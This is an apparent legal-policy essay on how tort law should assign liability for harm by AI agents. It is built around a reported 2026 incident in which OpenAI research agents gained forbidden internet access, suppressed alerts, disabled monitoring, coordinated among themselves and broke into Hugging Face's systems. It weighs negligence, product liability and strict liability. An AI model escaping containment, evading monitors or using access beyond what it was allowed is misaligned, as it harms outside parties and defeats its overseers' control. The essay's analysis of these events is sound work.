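The hazard frame fits what happened outside the model. Because OpenAI failed to contain the agents, they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, much as a laboratory leak harms its neighbours. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI contractor who has audited nuclear plants, pointed out that the test environment was never truly sealed, because agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect sensitive systems from the internet. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports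 that no laws governed the security of internal deployments at the time.

OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the incident either. Booth reports that the laws in California and New York applied only if an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. An explosives company, by contrast, has 24 hours to report missing dynamite. A similar rule for AI would have saved perhaps a day if the 24 hours had started with the alert on 19 July. If they had started when an OpenAI team saw the forbidden internet access in late May, officials could have known roughly six weeks before the break-in.

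The incident may have been ordinary carelessness. OpenAI had warnings, left a connection open and resumed its tests too soon, and a well-run laboratory might have contained the same model. But better containment may not be enough as models improve. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped test environments before and that nobody could fix every weakness a creative AI might find. The company's training failures made the agents more likely to attack, and its containment failures exposed outsiders to the attack. Fixing either might have protected Hugging Face, so the incident is compatible with both frames.

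### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents, and is not asking for damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

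Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the anti-hacking law requires. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The events of May and early July suggest that OpenAI had reason to know its agents were evading controls, but they are weaker evidence that anyone there knew the agents would attack another company.

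LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association proceed on a similar argument in 2023, so the claim has some chance. Hugging Face would have a more direct claim, but it is not a party to the suit. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the case is still open.

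California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. In *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), Bonta calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing a "dangerous product" without proper oversight. That accusation seems to draw on both views of AI safety, since "product" suggests product quality and the complaint about oversight of a dangerous test suggests a distinct hazard class. Neither lawsuit requires a court to find that the model was legally defective.

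Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A judge might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Bonta's requests for new safety practices and the surrender of profits could matter much more.

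### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it did so after a research model gained limited internet access. It had also disclosed that agents had visited government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

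OpenAI described its new controls in November. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends its model output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The 35-second limit would not have helped much in July, because the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eight days after they broke into Hugging Face. The automatic stop is more relevant to that failure, but it depends on the monitor working. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A physical break in the connection is more dependable because it does not rely on detecting anything, but it makes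 some useful work harder, since many agents need the internet.

### Tigers, dogs and bus drivers

Courts have long dealt with harm from things and people that act for themselves. American law usually makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for injuries that result from its dangerous nature. If a tiger escapes from a well-built enclosure and mauls a passer-by, the keeper has to pay even if nobody was careless. This resembles treating AI as a distinct hazard class, because the tiger is not defective and the keeper's main job is to contain it.

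The comparison to wild animals works best for a model under test that has strong hacking abilities and few safeguards, and less well for an agent that books meeting rooms. The American Law Institute defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A judge can easily identify a tiger, but the same AI model might be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The rule also covers physical harm to people and property, so it might not help a company like Hugging Face, which mainly lost confidential data.

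Under the traditional rule for dogs, an owner is strictly liable if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous, for instance because it had bitten someone before. Otherwise the victim generally has to prove that the owner was careless. By this reasoning, the unauthorised internet access in May was a warning about OpenAI's agents, and the company should have taken more responsibility for what they did next.

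But a bite is evidence about only one dog, and AI developers replace their models every few months. If each new model counted as a new dog, a developer would avoid strict liability after every release until that model showed dangerous behaviour. If all its models counted as the same dog, one bad experiment could make the developer strictly liable for much safer systems. The rule may also discourage testing, because a developer that looks for dangerous behaviour is more likely to find it and become liable. Considering what the developer had reason to know reduces this problem. California's dog-bite law goes further and makes owners liable even if the dog has never shown viciousness.

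Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival and damaged the other bus. The company had told him in writing not to race or obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was trying to win passengers for it. OpenAI's agents similarly used forbidden methods to pursue a task OpenAI had given them.

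The comparison with employment fits less well when an agent abandons its task. An employer is usually not liable for harm a bus driver causes while taking the bus across town to settle a private quarrel. In OpenAI's account, some agents stopped working on their own tests and began gaining access and collecting information for the group. If the rule for employees applied, the developer might escape liability because its agents had strayed so far from their instructions, which would protect developers in some of the cases where they had least control.

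Employees can also lose their jobs, pay damages or go to prison, so the law can deter them directly as well as through their employers. Nobody can sue an AI agent or collect damages from it. An employer is also normally liable only if the employee did something legally wrong, and courts have no settled standard for what a reasonable AI agent would do. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries consider conduct closely analogous to a crime would avoid part of this problem.

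The three comparisons also depend on identifying a keeper, owner or employer. That was easy in the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI built and ran them. When a customer runs an agent, the customer looks more like the employer, but the developer trained the agent and may still control its safeguards.

### Who is responsible for an agent

Leicht's argument that autonomous agents break the chain from maker to tool to user has some basis in ordinary law. If someone lends a neighbour a hammer and the neighbour uses it to smash a window, the neighbour's choice normally relieves the lender of responsibility. An autonomous agent also comes between the developer's decision and the harm. It may choose a method that nobody suggested, and its developer may be unable to explain why.

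But the agent, unlike the neighbour, cannot be sued, so treating its choice like the neighbour's would leave the victim with nobody to hold responsible. Under American law, a third person's act also generally does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that act was what made the defendant careless. In *Stevens*, a thief's crime would not have excused a laboratory from its duty to guard its anthrax. For much the same reason, a developer that runs a hacking test has to guard against the agents hacking something else.

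Although the agents acted autonomously, OpenAI chose the model, the task and the level of safeguards, and it resumed the tests after the July outage. Holding a developer responsible for every surprising event that follows from running a model would be unfair, but whether an event was surprising is a separate question from whether the agents acted autonomously. A developer could foresee that agents would try to escape without knowing which company they would attack. After July 2026, other developers will find it harder to say that they could not have foreseen such an attack.

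Autonomy makes liability harder to assign when several companies are involved. Suppose a travel company builds an agent on another developer's model, and a traveller asks the agent to obtain a refund. A fraudulent message from a hotel's agent then tricks it into taking money from a third person's account. The traveller did nothing wrong. The travel company might have given its agent too much access, the developer might have trained the model to act too readily on messages from unknown sources, and the hotel might have failed to control its own agent. There may be several plausible defendants, each with a reason to blame the others.

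A 2026 proposal would assign liability according to how the human and the AI planned the act together. In the example, the traveller asked only for a refund, so the fraud was not part of their shared plan. If the agent had suggested taking the money and the traveller had agreed, the traveller should bear much more of the blame. This sensibly distinguishes users who knowingly take part in a harmful act from those whose agents surprise them. The agent's messages and records could provide evidence of the plan.

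Under this proposal, however, a user could reduce their share of the blame by giving vague instructions and not reading the agent's plan. A court would need to consider what the user should have checked as well as what they agreed to. The proposal also helps little with the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents planned the attack with one another and no human took part. Responsibility for that attack would have to depend on OpenAI's decisions to train the agents, reduce their safeguards and run them.

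## Negligence, product liability or strict liability

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in, the rule the court applied would determine what Hugging Face had to prove. Under negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. Under product liability, it would have to show that a model was defective and that OpenAI had distributed it. American law also applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so the victim has to show only that the activity caused the harm. Several lawyers want to extend that rule to frontier AI, but Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would work better.

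### A flooded mine and a damaged garage

In 1860 John Rylands, an English mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not known about the shafts, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* the English courts held him liable. Justice Blackburn wrote in 1866 that people who keep something on their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes do so at their own risk. The House of Lords agreed in 1868 but limited the rule to unusual uses of land.

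American courts have applied the idea mostly to blasting. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints a case from Brooklyn, where contractors digging a tunnel in 1962 set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage. She said the blast had wrecked it, but did not try to show that the contractors had been careless. Since 1893 New York had required proof of carelessness unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the victim's property, because judges feared that a stricter rule would hold back the building of towns. The state's highest court stopped requiring that proof in 1969. It pointed out that Spano was not trying to stop the blasting, and said the real question was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage".

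Under the general rule in section 519 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it does to other people or their property, even after taking the utmost care. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A blasting company is strictly liable if flying rock breaks a neighbour's window, but not if one of its lorries hits the neighbour's car.

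Section 520 gives judges six factors to consider:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to others
- how likely it is that the harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Restatement (Third) replaced this list in 2010 with two requirements, set out in section 20. The activity must pose a serious and foreseeable danger of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving is in common usage, so it fails the test regardless of how many people it kills.

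### The leaking tank car

In January 1979 a railway tank car began leaking in a yard just south of Chicago. It had arrived with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical used to make plastics. About 3,000 residents had to leave their homes for a few hours. The railway that ran the yard, Indiana Harbor Belt, spent $981,022.75 on decontamination and sued American Cyanamid, the manufacturer that had filled the car.

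The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. According to Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, the judge considered the location most important, because a leak near homes could do much more harm than one elsewhere. Cyanamid argued that shipping acrylonitrile was common because it happened almost daily. The judge replied that what mattered was how many people took part, and very few ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile.

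In 1990 Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. He concluded that reasonable care could have prevented the leak. Someone had failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, and the chemical itself had not eaten through the valves. The threat of a negligence claim, he argued, is enough to deter that kind of failure.

Posner thought strict liability was useful for accidents that care cannot prevent. It gives a company a reason to move the activity, do less of it or replace it with something safer, as when a demolition firm uses a wrecking ball instead of dynamite. In his model case, from 1822, a balloonist came down in a vegetable garden in New York City, and a crowd rushed to help and trampled the crop. Nobody could steer a balloon precisely at the time, but the balloonist could have flown somewhere less populated. Chemical shipments were harder to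 reroute away from cities, because railway hubs are there and a longer route on worse track might cause more accidents.

The railway's lawyers had stressed the danger of acrylonitrile. Posner replied that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". Natural gas is flammable and poisonous, for example, but operating a gas well is not abnormally dangerous. Acrylonitrile was the 53rd most hazardous of the 125 hazardous materials that railways carried in the largest volumes, so the trial judge's reasoning would also have covered at least the 52 more hazardous ones. A federal court in Nebraska followed Posner in a 2005 case about hydrogen sulfide, according to *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016).

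People who call frontier AI a hazard and expect strict liability to follow therefore have to say which activity is abnormally dangerous, because a model's capabilities do not determine that.

Sykes thinks Posner reached a sensible result but could have given the simpler reason that the railway was taking part in the shipment and had accepted the risk. A security firm that agreed to help run a hacking test might face the same objection if the test damaged its computers. Hugging Face would not, because it knew nothing about OpenAI's test.

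### Training, testing and selling

The table applies the six factors to three things that developers do.

| Factor | Training a frontier model | Testing its hacking ability internally | Offering a chatbot to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Low, if the model has no route to the internet | High, judging by the escapes of 2026 | Near certain across hundreds of millions of users, but tiny in any one conversation |
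| Harm likely to be great | Only if the model escapes or someone steals it | Depends on which systems the agents reach | Usually to one person at a time, but much worse if a criminal gets past the filters |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Doubtful | Disputed | Yes |
| Not in common usage | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Inappropriate to the place | Hardly applies | Yes, if the test computers can reach the internet | Hardly applies |
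| Dangers outweigh value | Disputed | Probably not, if the test is well contained | Not for most uses |

On Posner's approach, the choice between negligence and strict liability depends mainly on whether care can eliminate the risk. The Hugging Face break-in looks rather like the leaking tank car, because OpenAI left a connection open and resumed its tests after a warning. If disconnecting the computers is enough to contain a model, negligence law can deal with developers that fail to do it. Testing will be more like blasting, which is subject to strict liability, if future models can escape even from well-designed tests.

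Courts don't treat driving as abnormally dangerous, even though careful drivers sometimes kill people, largely because driving is so common. Chatbots will also do some harm whatever their developers do, because no filter catches everything. Whether courts treat them like driving may depend on whether the judge counts the few companies that build frontier models or the many people who use them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that training and deploying these models is clearly uncommon because it requires enormous computing power. Ramakrishnan replies that this argument will become harder to maintain as more developers, including some outside the United States, acquire models with dangerous capabilities.

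The factor about place is easier to apply to AI if a network connection counts as a kind of location. Running a hacking test on a computer that can reach the internet is then like blasting in Brooklyn rather than in a desert. The developer can choose to run the test on an isolated machine, just as the balloonist could choose to fly somewhere less crowded.

The Third Restatement's test is harder to meet. It covers only the danger that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and a criminal who uses a chatbot to attack a hospital is not taking reasonable care. The test therefore seems to exclude the risk of deliberate misuse, although that risk is one of the main reasons people call frontier AI a hazard. A model that escapes from a careful evaluation meets this requirement more easily, since nobody has misused it. But the test also requires a risk of physical harm, and stolen data would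 not normally count.

Internal testing is therefore the strongest candidate of the three activities to be classed as abnormally dangerous. Even there, a court might well decide that carelessness caused the harm so far.

### Making developers pay for every accident

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the basic problem is economic, because developers make the decisions about frontier AI while much of the risk falls on other people. Strict liability would make developers bear the cost.

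Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but each hacking test still has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a break-in that costs outsiders $10 million. The expected harm is $10,000 per test. If a test is worth $4,000 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, running it leaves society $6,000 worse off. Under negligence, a careful developer does not pay for the break-ins, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $10,000, so it cancels the test or finds a safer way to run it.

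Weil also thinks strict liability would be easier for courts to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. It would also give developers a reason to invent new safety measures, whereas negligence requires them only to adopt established ones. It has the same advantage over product liability, because a technology that nobody knows how to make safe has few defects in the legal sense.

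The legal scholar Renee Henson makes a narrower proposal, defending strict liability for catastrophic harms that AI models cause. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, starts from the developers' own account of their technology, in which hacking abilities are growing quickly and safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro argues that if some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever developers do, AI should be treated as ultrahazardous, like dynamite and nuclear waste. A victim might then be able to recover full damages from either the company hosting the model or the person using it.

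Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to injuries and property damage, and that they might not extend it to stolen data or financial loss. State legislatures could extend it instead.

### A bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law for legislatures to adopt. As Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains, developers would be strictly liable only when a frontier model caused catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

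- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of $1 billion or more.

The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Liability would fall on the companies that train or control them. Ordinary software firms, university researchers, businesses that deploy a frontier model and their customers would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole amount from any of them. The developers would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

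Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury. Attorneys general could also sue, and existing claims for negligence and defective products would remain available. Like California's current law, the bill would stop a developer from arguing that its AI had acted on its own.

A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of versions that others derived from it. This addresses the risk that a filter may stop working once other people can alter the model. But lawyers would dispute what counts as "reasonably foreseeable", a familiar phrase from negligence law, because almost any use of a general model is foreseeable in broad terms. The five-year limit is also somewhat arbitrary. The model may be obsolete by then, but someone could still use it in an attack.

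The thresholds would leave most everyday uses of AI under the ordinary rules, but would create a sharp cutoff. If an AI-assisted attack killed 99 people, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, but if it killed 100, none of the families would. The bill also allows harm to be added up over any 12 months, so 100 separate deaths involving a popular chatbot might qualify, even though they would have little in common with a bioweapon attack. The Hugging Face break-in would not have come close to the thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage.

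### Benefits the developer is not paid for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers also create benefits nobody pays them for. Strict liability would make a developer pay for all the harm its models caused, even though it is paid for only part of the good they do. The developer might then withhold things worth having.

In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into computers and steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a developer gives a university a copy of its model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases, but the university adapts it carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks hardly any court would make the developer pay in either case unless the developer had some reason to expect trouble. A strict liability rule covering all misuse would make the developer pay in both cases.

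He has a similar worry about medical advice. If a chatbot confidently invents a symptom, it might be fair to make the developer compensate someone who relied on it. But a good doctor sometimes suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If developers had to pay each time a model did the same, they might train their models to refuse medical questions, and many people would lose useful advice.

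Supporters of strict liability can reply that an activity that cannot pay for the damage it does ought to stop. An English judge said much the same in 1880, in a case about a dangerous machine. Ramakrishnan responds that the choice is rarely between having AI and not having it. Strict liability would also affect which customers a developer serves and how its models answer particular questions. For example, a developer might sell to businesses rather than to the public because many members of the public have mental health problems.

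Weil and Shavell both suggest keeping strict liability and subsidizing the benefits separately. If each hacking test in the earlier example also revealed flaws worth $8,000 to other companies, it would be worth $12,000 in all, and it should go ahead despite the $10,000 of expected harm. Strict liability alone would stop it, because the developer receives only $4,000 of the value. An $8,000 grant for each test would make it worthwhile for the developer. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, and sees no reason to add a hidden one by letting developers avoid paying for the harm they cause.

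*Just Strict Liability* makes a related criticism of negligence law, arguing that once judges treat strict liability as a policy tool, they can classify activities they favour as ordinarily dangerous, and the lenient negligence rule then works as a subsidy.

Ramakrishnan gives a good reason to doubt that subsidies would fix the incentives strict liability creates for released models. Suppose that answering a question about the safe dose of a common medicine earns a developer 1 cent, gives users another 50 cents of benefit, and causes an expected 20 cents of harm because a few people misuse the information. Society gains 31 cents from each answer, but under strict liability the developer loses 19 cents. A grant of $100 million a year would not change the developer's decision not to answer, because the company would receive the money either way. The government would have to subsidize particular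 kinds of answers in particular circumstances, and no agency is likely to manage that.

The argument about lost benefits is a strong reason not to impose strict liability on chatbots generally, but a much weaker one for an agent that escapes during an internal test. A developer runs far fewer tests than a chatbot gives answers, and officials could pay for a test or commission one themselves. A developer can also contain a test more securely without refusing to help anyone with their medicine.

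### Selling dynamite and using it

Most American courts have refused to hold companies strictly liable for selling dangerous things that other people then use. The Third Restatement says the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not in their sale. Posner took a similar view of manufacturers whose products become dangerous after leaving the factory. Ramakrishnan expects this to be a serious obstacle to claims against AI developers.

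Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* explains that blasting is different because the explosion does harm essentially by itself, and the victim is usually a bystander who happens to own property nearby. A model that escapes from a test and attacks another company fits this description fairly well. When a gang tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack, the description doesn't fit, because the gang's choices are an important part of the cause.

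A developer that publishes a model's weights looks like a seller, since other people run the model on their own computers. The comparison is less exact when customers use the model on the developer's servers. A gunmaker is not present when someone fires its gun, but when a customer uses a hosted model in an attack, the model is running on equipment the developer controls. That control could justify a duty to monitor customers, but it does not show that the developer should pay for harm that reasonable monitoring fails to prevent.

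In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell calls it a serious policy mistake to exempt dangerous activities from strict liability because many people engage in them. He also finds that courts interpret "common" so broadly that very few activities clearly count as uncommon. His economic argument is strong, since a danger does not become smaller when more people create it. But he is proposing to change the law, and a victim suing today would still face the common-usage rule.

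### Whether release can be careless

One weakness of negligence is that courts usually consider how carefully someone does something, but seldom how much they do it. If a lorry driver takes a longer route because it is prettier, the extra miles increase the danger to pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for that reason. Strict liability would give the driver a reason to take the shorter route.

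According to Ramakrishnan, Weil applied this argument to frontier AI in a July 2026 manuscript. If a model causes harm through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, there may be no precaution the developer should have taken, in which case a negligence claim would fail.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with such a risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has found no AI case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release.

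This argument is convincing for a model that should never have been released to the public, but less so for smaller decisions about quantity. A jury could conclude that a developer should not have run a reckless test, but it would struggle to decide whether 500 well-run tests a year were too many and 300 would have been enough. Strict liability leaves the developer to work out how many tests are worth running.

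### Malfunction as evidence

Critics of negligence usually object that victims cannot prove it. Ramakrishnan's proposed inference from egregious malfunction would help with this. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, or tells a psychotic user that his mother really is plotting to kill him, the family could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer. He also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

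The idea is similar to the inference the California court drew from Gladys Escola's exploding bottle. It would be particularly useful in AI cases because expert witnesses may be hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some probably still own shares. Independent testers depend on developers for access to new models, so they may hesitate to testify against one.

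The proposal would give victims less reason to investigate what happened inside the company, because they would no longer have to prove carelessness. Such investigations can reveal facts that embarrass the company or prompt regulators to act. The Raine family, for instance, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan still thinks it would be unfair to make victims with strong claims carry out expensive investigations for everyone else's benefit. Many would investigate anyway, because juries tend to award more when a company has behaved badly.

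Victims must also show that the carelessness caused their injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, they must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will make this difficult to prove, which is another reason he prefers strict liability.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a seaman went missing from a ship, apparently overboard, and the captain did not turn back to look for him because the last sighting was over five hours old. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. Courts might do the same for someone suing over a skipped safety test. Strict liability would still leave some disputes about causation,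 because the victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a particular model.

A harder problem is that negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. It covers financial loss and emotional distress only in limited circumstances, so the pensioner defrauded with a chatbot's help might have no claim, however careless the developer was. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to cover acts by AI agents that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them. He points to a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might do so. A developer's connection with an agent is even closer than a bank's with an employee, since the developer made the agent.

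He gives an example that closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in. A model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. Existing tort law gives the company no remedy, so he suggests that judges create a new duty by borrowing from the federal anti-hacking statute. Without such a change, Hugging Face would struggle to recover its losses under any of the three rules, because the data theft was not physical harm and OpenAI had not distributed the research model that did most of the damage.

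### Reasons not to look

Liability can also discourage a company from investigating its own products. If a developer tests for a dangerous behaviour and finds it, the test report may help a victim prove that the model caused an injury. The report may also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to higher damages. A developer that does not test has less evidence to hand over in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan notes that manufacturers of toxic substances have long faced the same temptation not to investigate.

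The problem is worse for frontier AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. If they do not study how a model might deceive its operators or help someone make a biological weapon, few outsiders can. If OpenAI did keep most of its loss-of-control incidents from the public, as California's attorney general alleges, fear of lawsuits could explain it, but so could fear of bad publicity.

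Strict liability would reduce the problem in one way, because victims would no longer need to show that the developer knew about the danger, so a report revealing that knowledge would matter less. But it would also make evidence that the model caused the harm more important, which would increase the problem, because victims would need to prove almost nothing else.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers may have records showing that a criminal used the model in an attack. If it publishes the weights instead, it has no such records, and victims may never trace the attack to the model. This gives the developer a perverse reason to choose open-weight release, the riskier option. Negligence law discourages that choice because a jury might punish it as careless. Strict liability lacks this deterrent because a court does not consider whether the choice was reasonable.

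Ramakrishnan suggests several laws under which a developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, had not hired independent investigators, or had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. The last would give every company a reason to study its competitors' safety measures, though it might also make the first company to adopt a measure unpopular with the others. He doubts that such laws would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives developers some reason not to look for harms, and the worst harms could bankrupt them.

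### Which rule for which harm

Product liability suits an ordinary user injured by a chatbot's obvious malfunction, at least where courts accept that the chatbot is a product. The user should not have to investigate the developer's engineering, and developers can be made to pay for such failures without having to withhold much that people value. Where courts call the chatbot a service, negligence law would give nearly the same protection if courts inferred negligence from the malfunction. Negligence law would also cover unreleased models, such as the sales agent that encourages a man's delusions about his brother.

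Negligence is better than strict liability for answers that are reasonable but turn out badly. Some plausible but wrong diagnoses are unavoidable in giving medical advice, and making developers pay for every one would lead to too many refusals. The risk-utility test in product law should usually produce similar results, since it also weighs an answer's benefits against its dangers.

Negligence also suits most deliberate misuse. A developer should pay if it ignored a worthwhile filter, failed to close a suspicious account or gave a dangerous model to someone it had reason to distrust. It should not automatically pay when a criminal gets past good safeguards, since the surest way to avoid that liability would be to deny the model to the hospital's security team as well. Negligence also works for open weights, where a court can consider what the public gained from publication and whether criminals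 already had something as good.

Strict liability makes the most sense when a model escapes from its developer's own computers and harms a stranger. The developer decides whether to run the model, how many times and with what connections, while the victim has no say and may get nothing in return. Legislatures would have to extend the rule to stolen data and the cost of repairing computer systems, because the present doctrine covers only physical harm. They should also apply it to escapes during training and everyday internal use as well as tests. Otherwise a developer could reduce its liability by testing less, when it should instead test on computers that have no route to anyone else's.

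## When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to prevent escapes like the Hugging Face break-in, because the developer can afford to pay for the damage. It works less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so if a disaster would already take everything it has, one ten times worse would cost it no more. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

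### A $50 billion company and a $1 trillion disaster

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But victims can collect no more than $50 billion, so the developer's expected payout is $50 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm.

An AI start-up may not be able to pay even the full value of its assets. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that most of those assets are things like its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff. These are hard to sell after a bankruptcy, and the staff can leave.

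Now suppose that extra precautions costing $40 million a year would halve the chance of disaster.

| Each year | Without the precautions | With the precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected payout under strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Expected payout under negligence | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |

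The precautions are worth more to society than they cost, but under strict liability the developer does not take them, because spending $40 million saves it only $25 million. Under negligence it does take them, because the same $40 million removes its entire $50 million exposure.

Ramakrishnan uses this point against strict liability for catastrophes. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit. Under a negligence rule, it has a reason to choose the safer release, because a jury might then decide that it had been careful enough. He adds that a negligence rule helps a company's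 lawyers argue for caution, since they can tell managers that better testing might save the company even if the disaster happens.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply strict liability only to catastrophes, where this problem is worst. It would probably work as intended for a $2 billion disaster, but for a $1 trillion one it could give the developer less reason to take precautions than negligence law does.

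### When negligence fails too

The comparison assumes that courts judge care correctly and that these precautions meet the legal standard. The result can easily change if either assumption is wrong.

- A jury may blame a careful developer. If the developer thinks it has more than a 40% chance of losing in court despite its precautions, they save it less than $40 million, so it skips them.
- A careless developer may escape. If victims have more than a 20% chance of failing to prove carelessness, the developer's expected payout without the precautions is below $40 million, and again it skips them.
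- The legal standard may be higher. If reasonable care costs $60 million a year, the developer does better to ignore the standard and accept an expected loss of $50 million.

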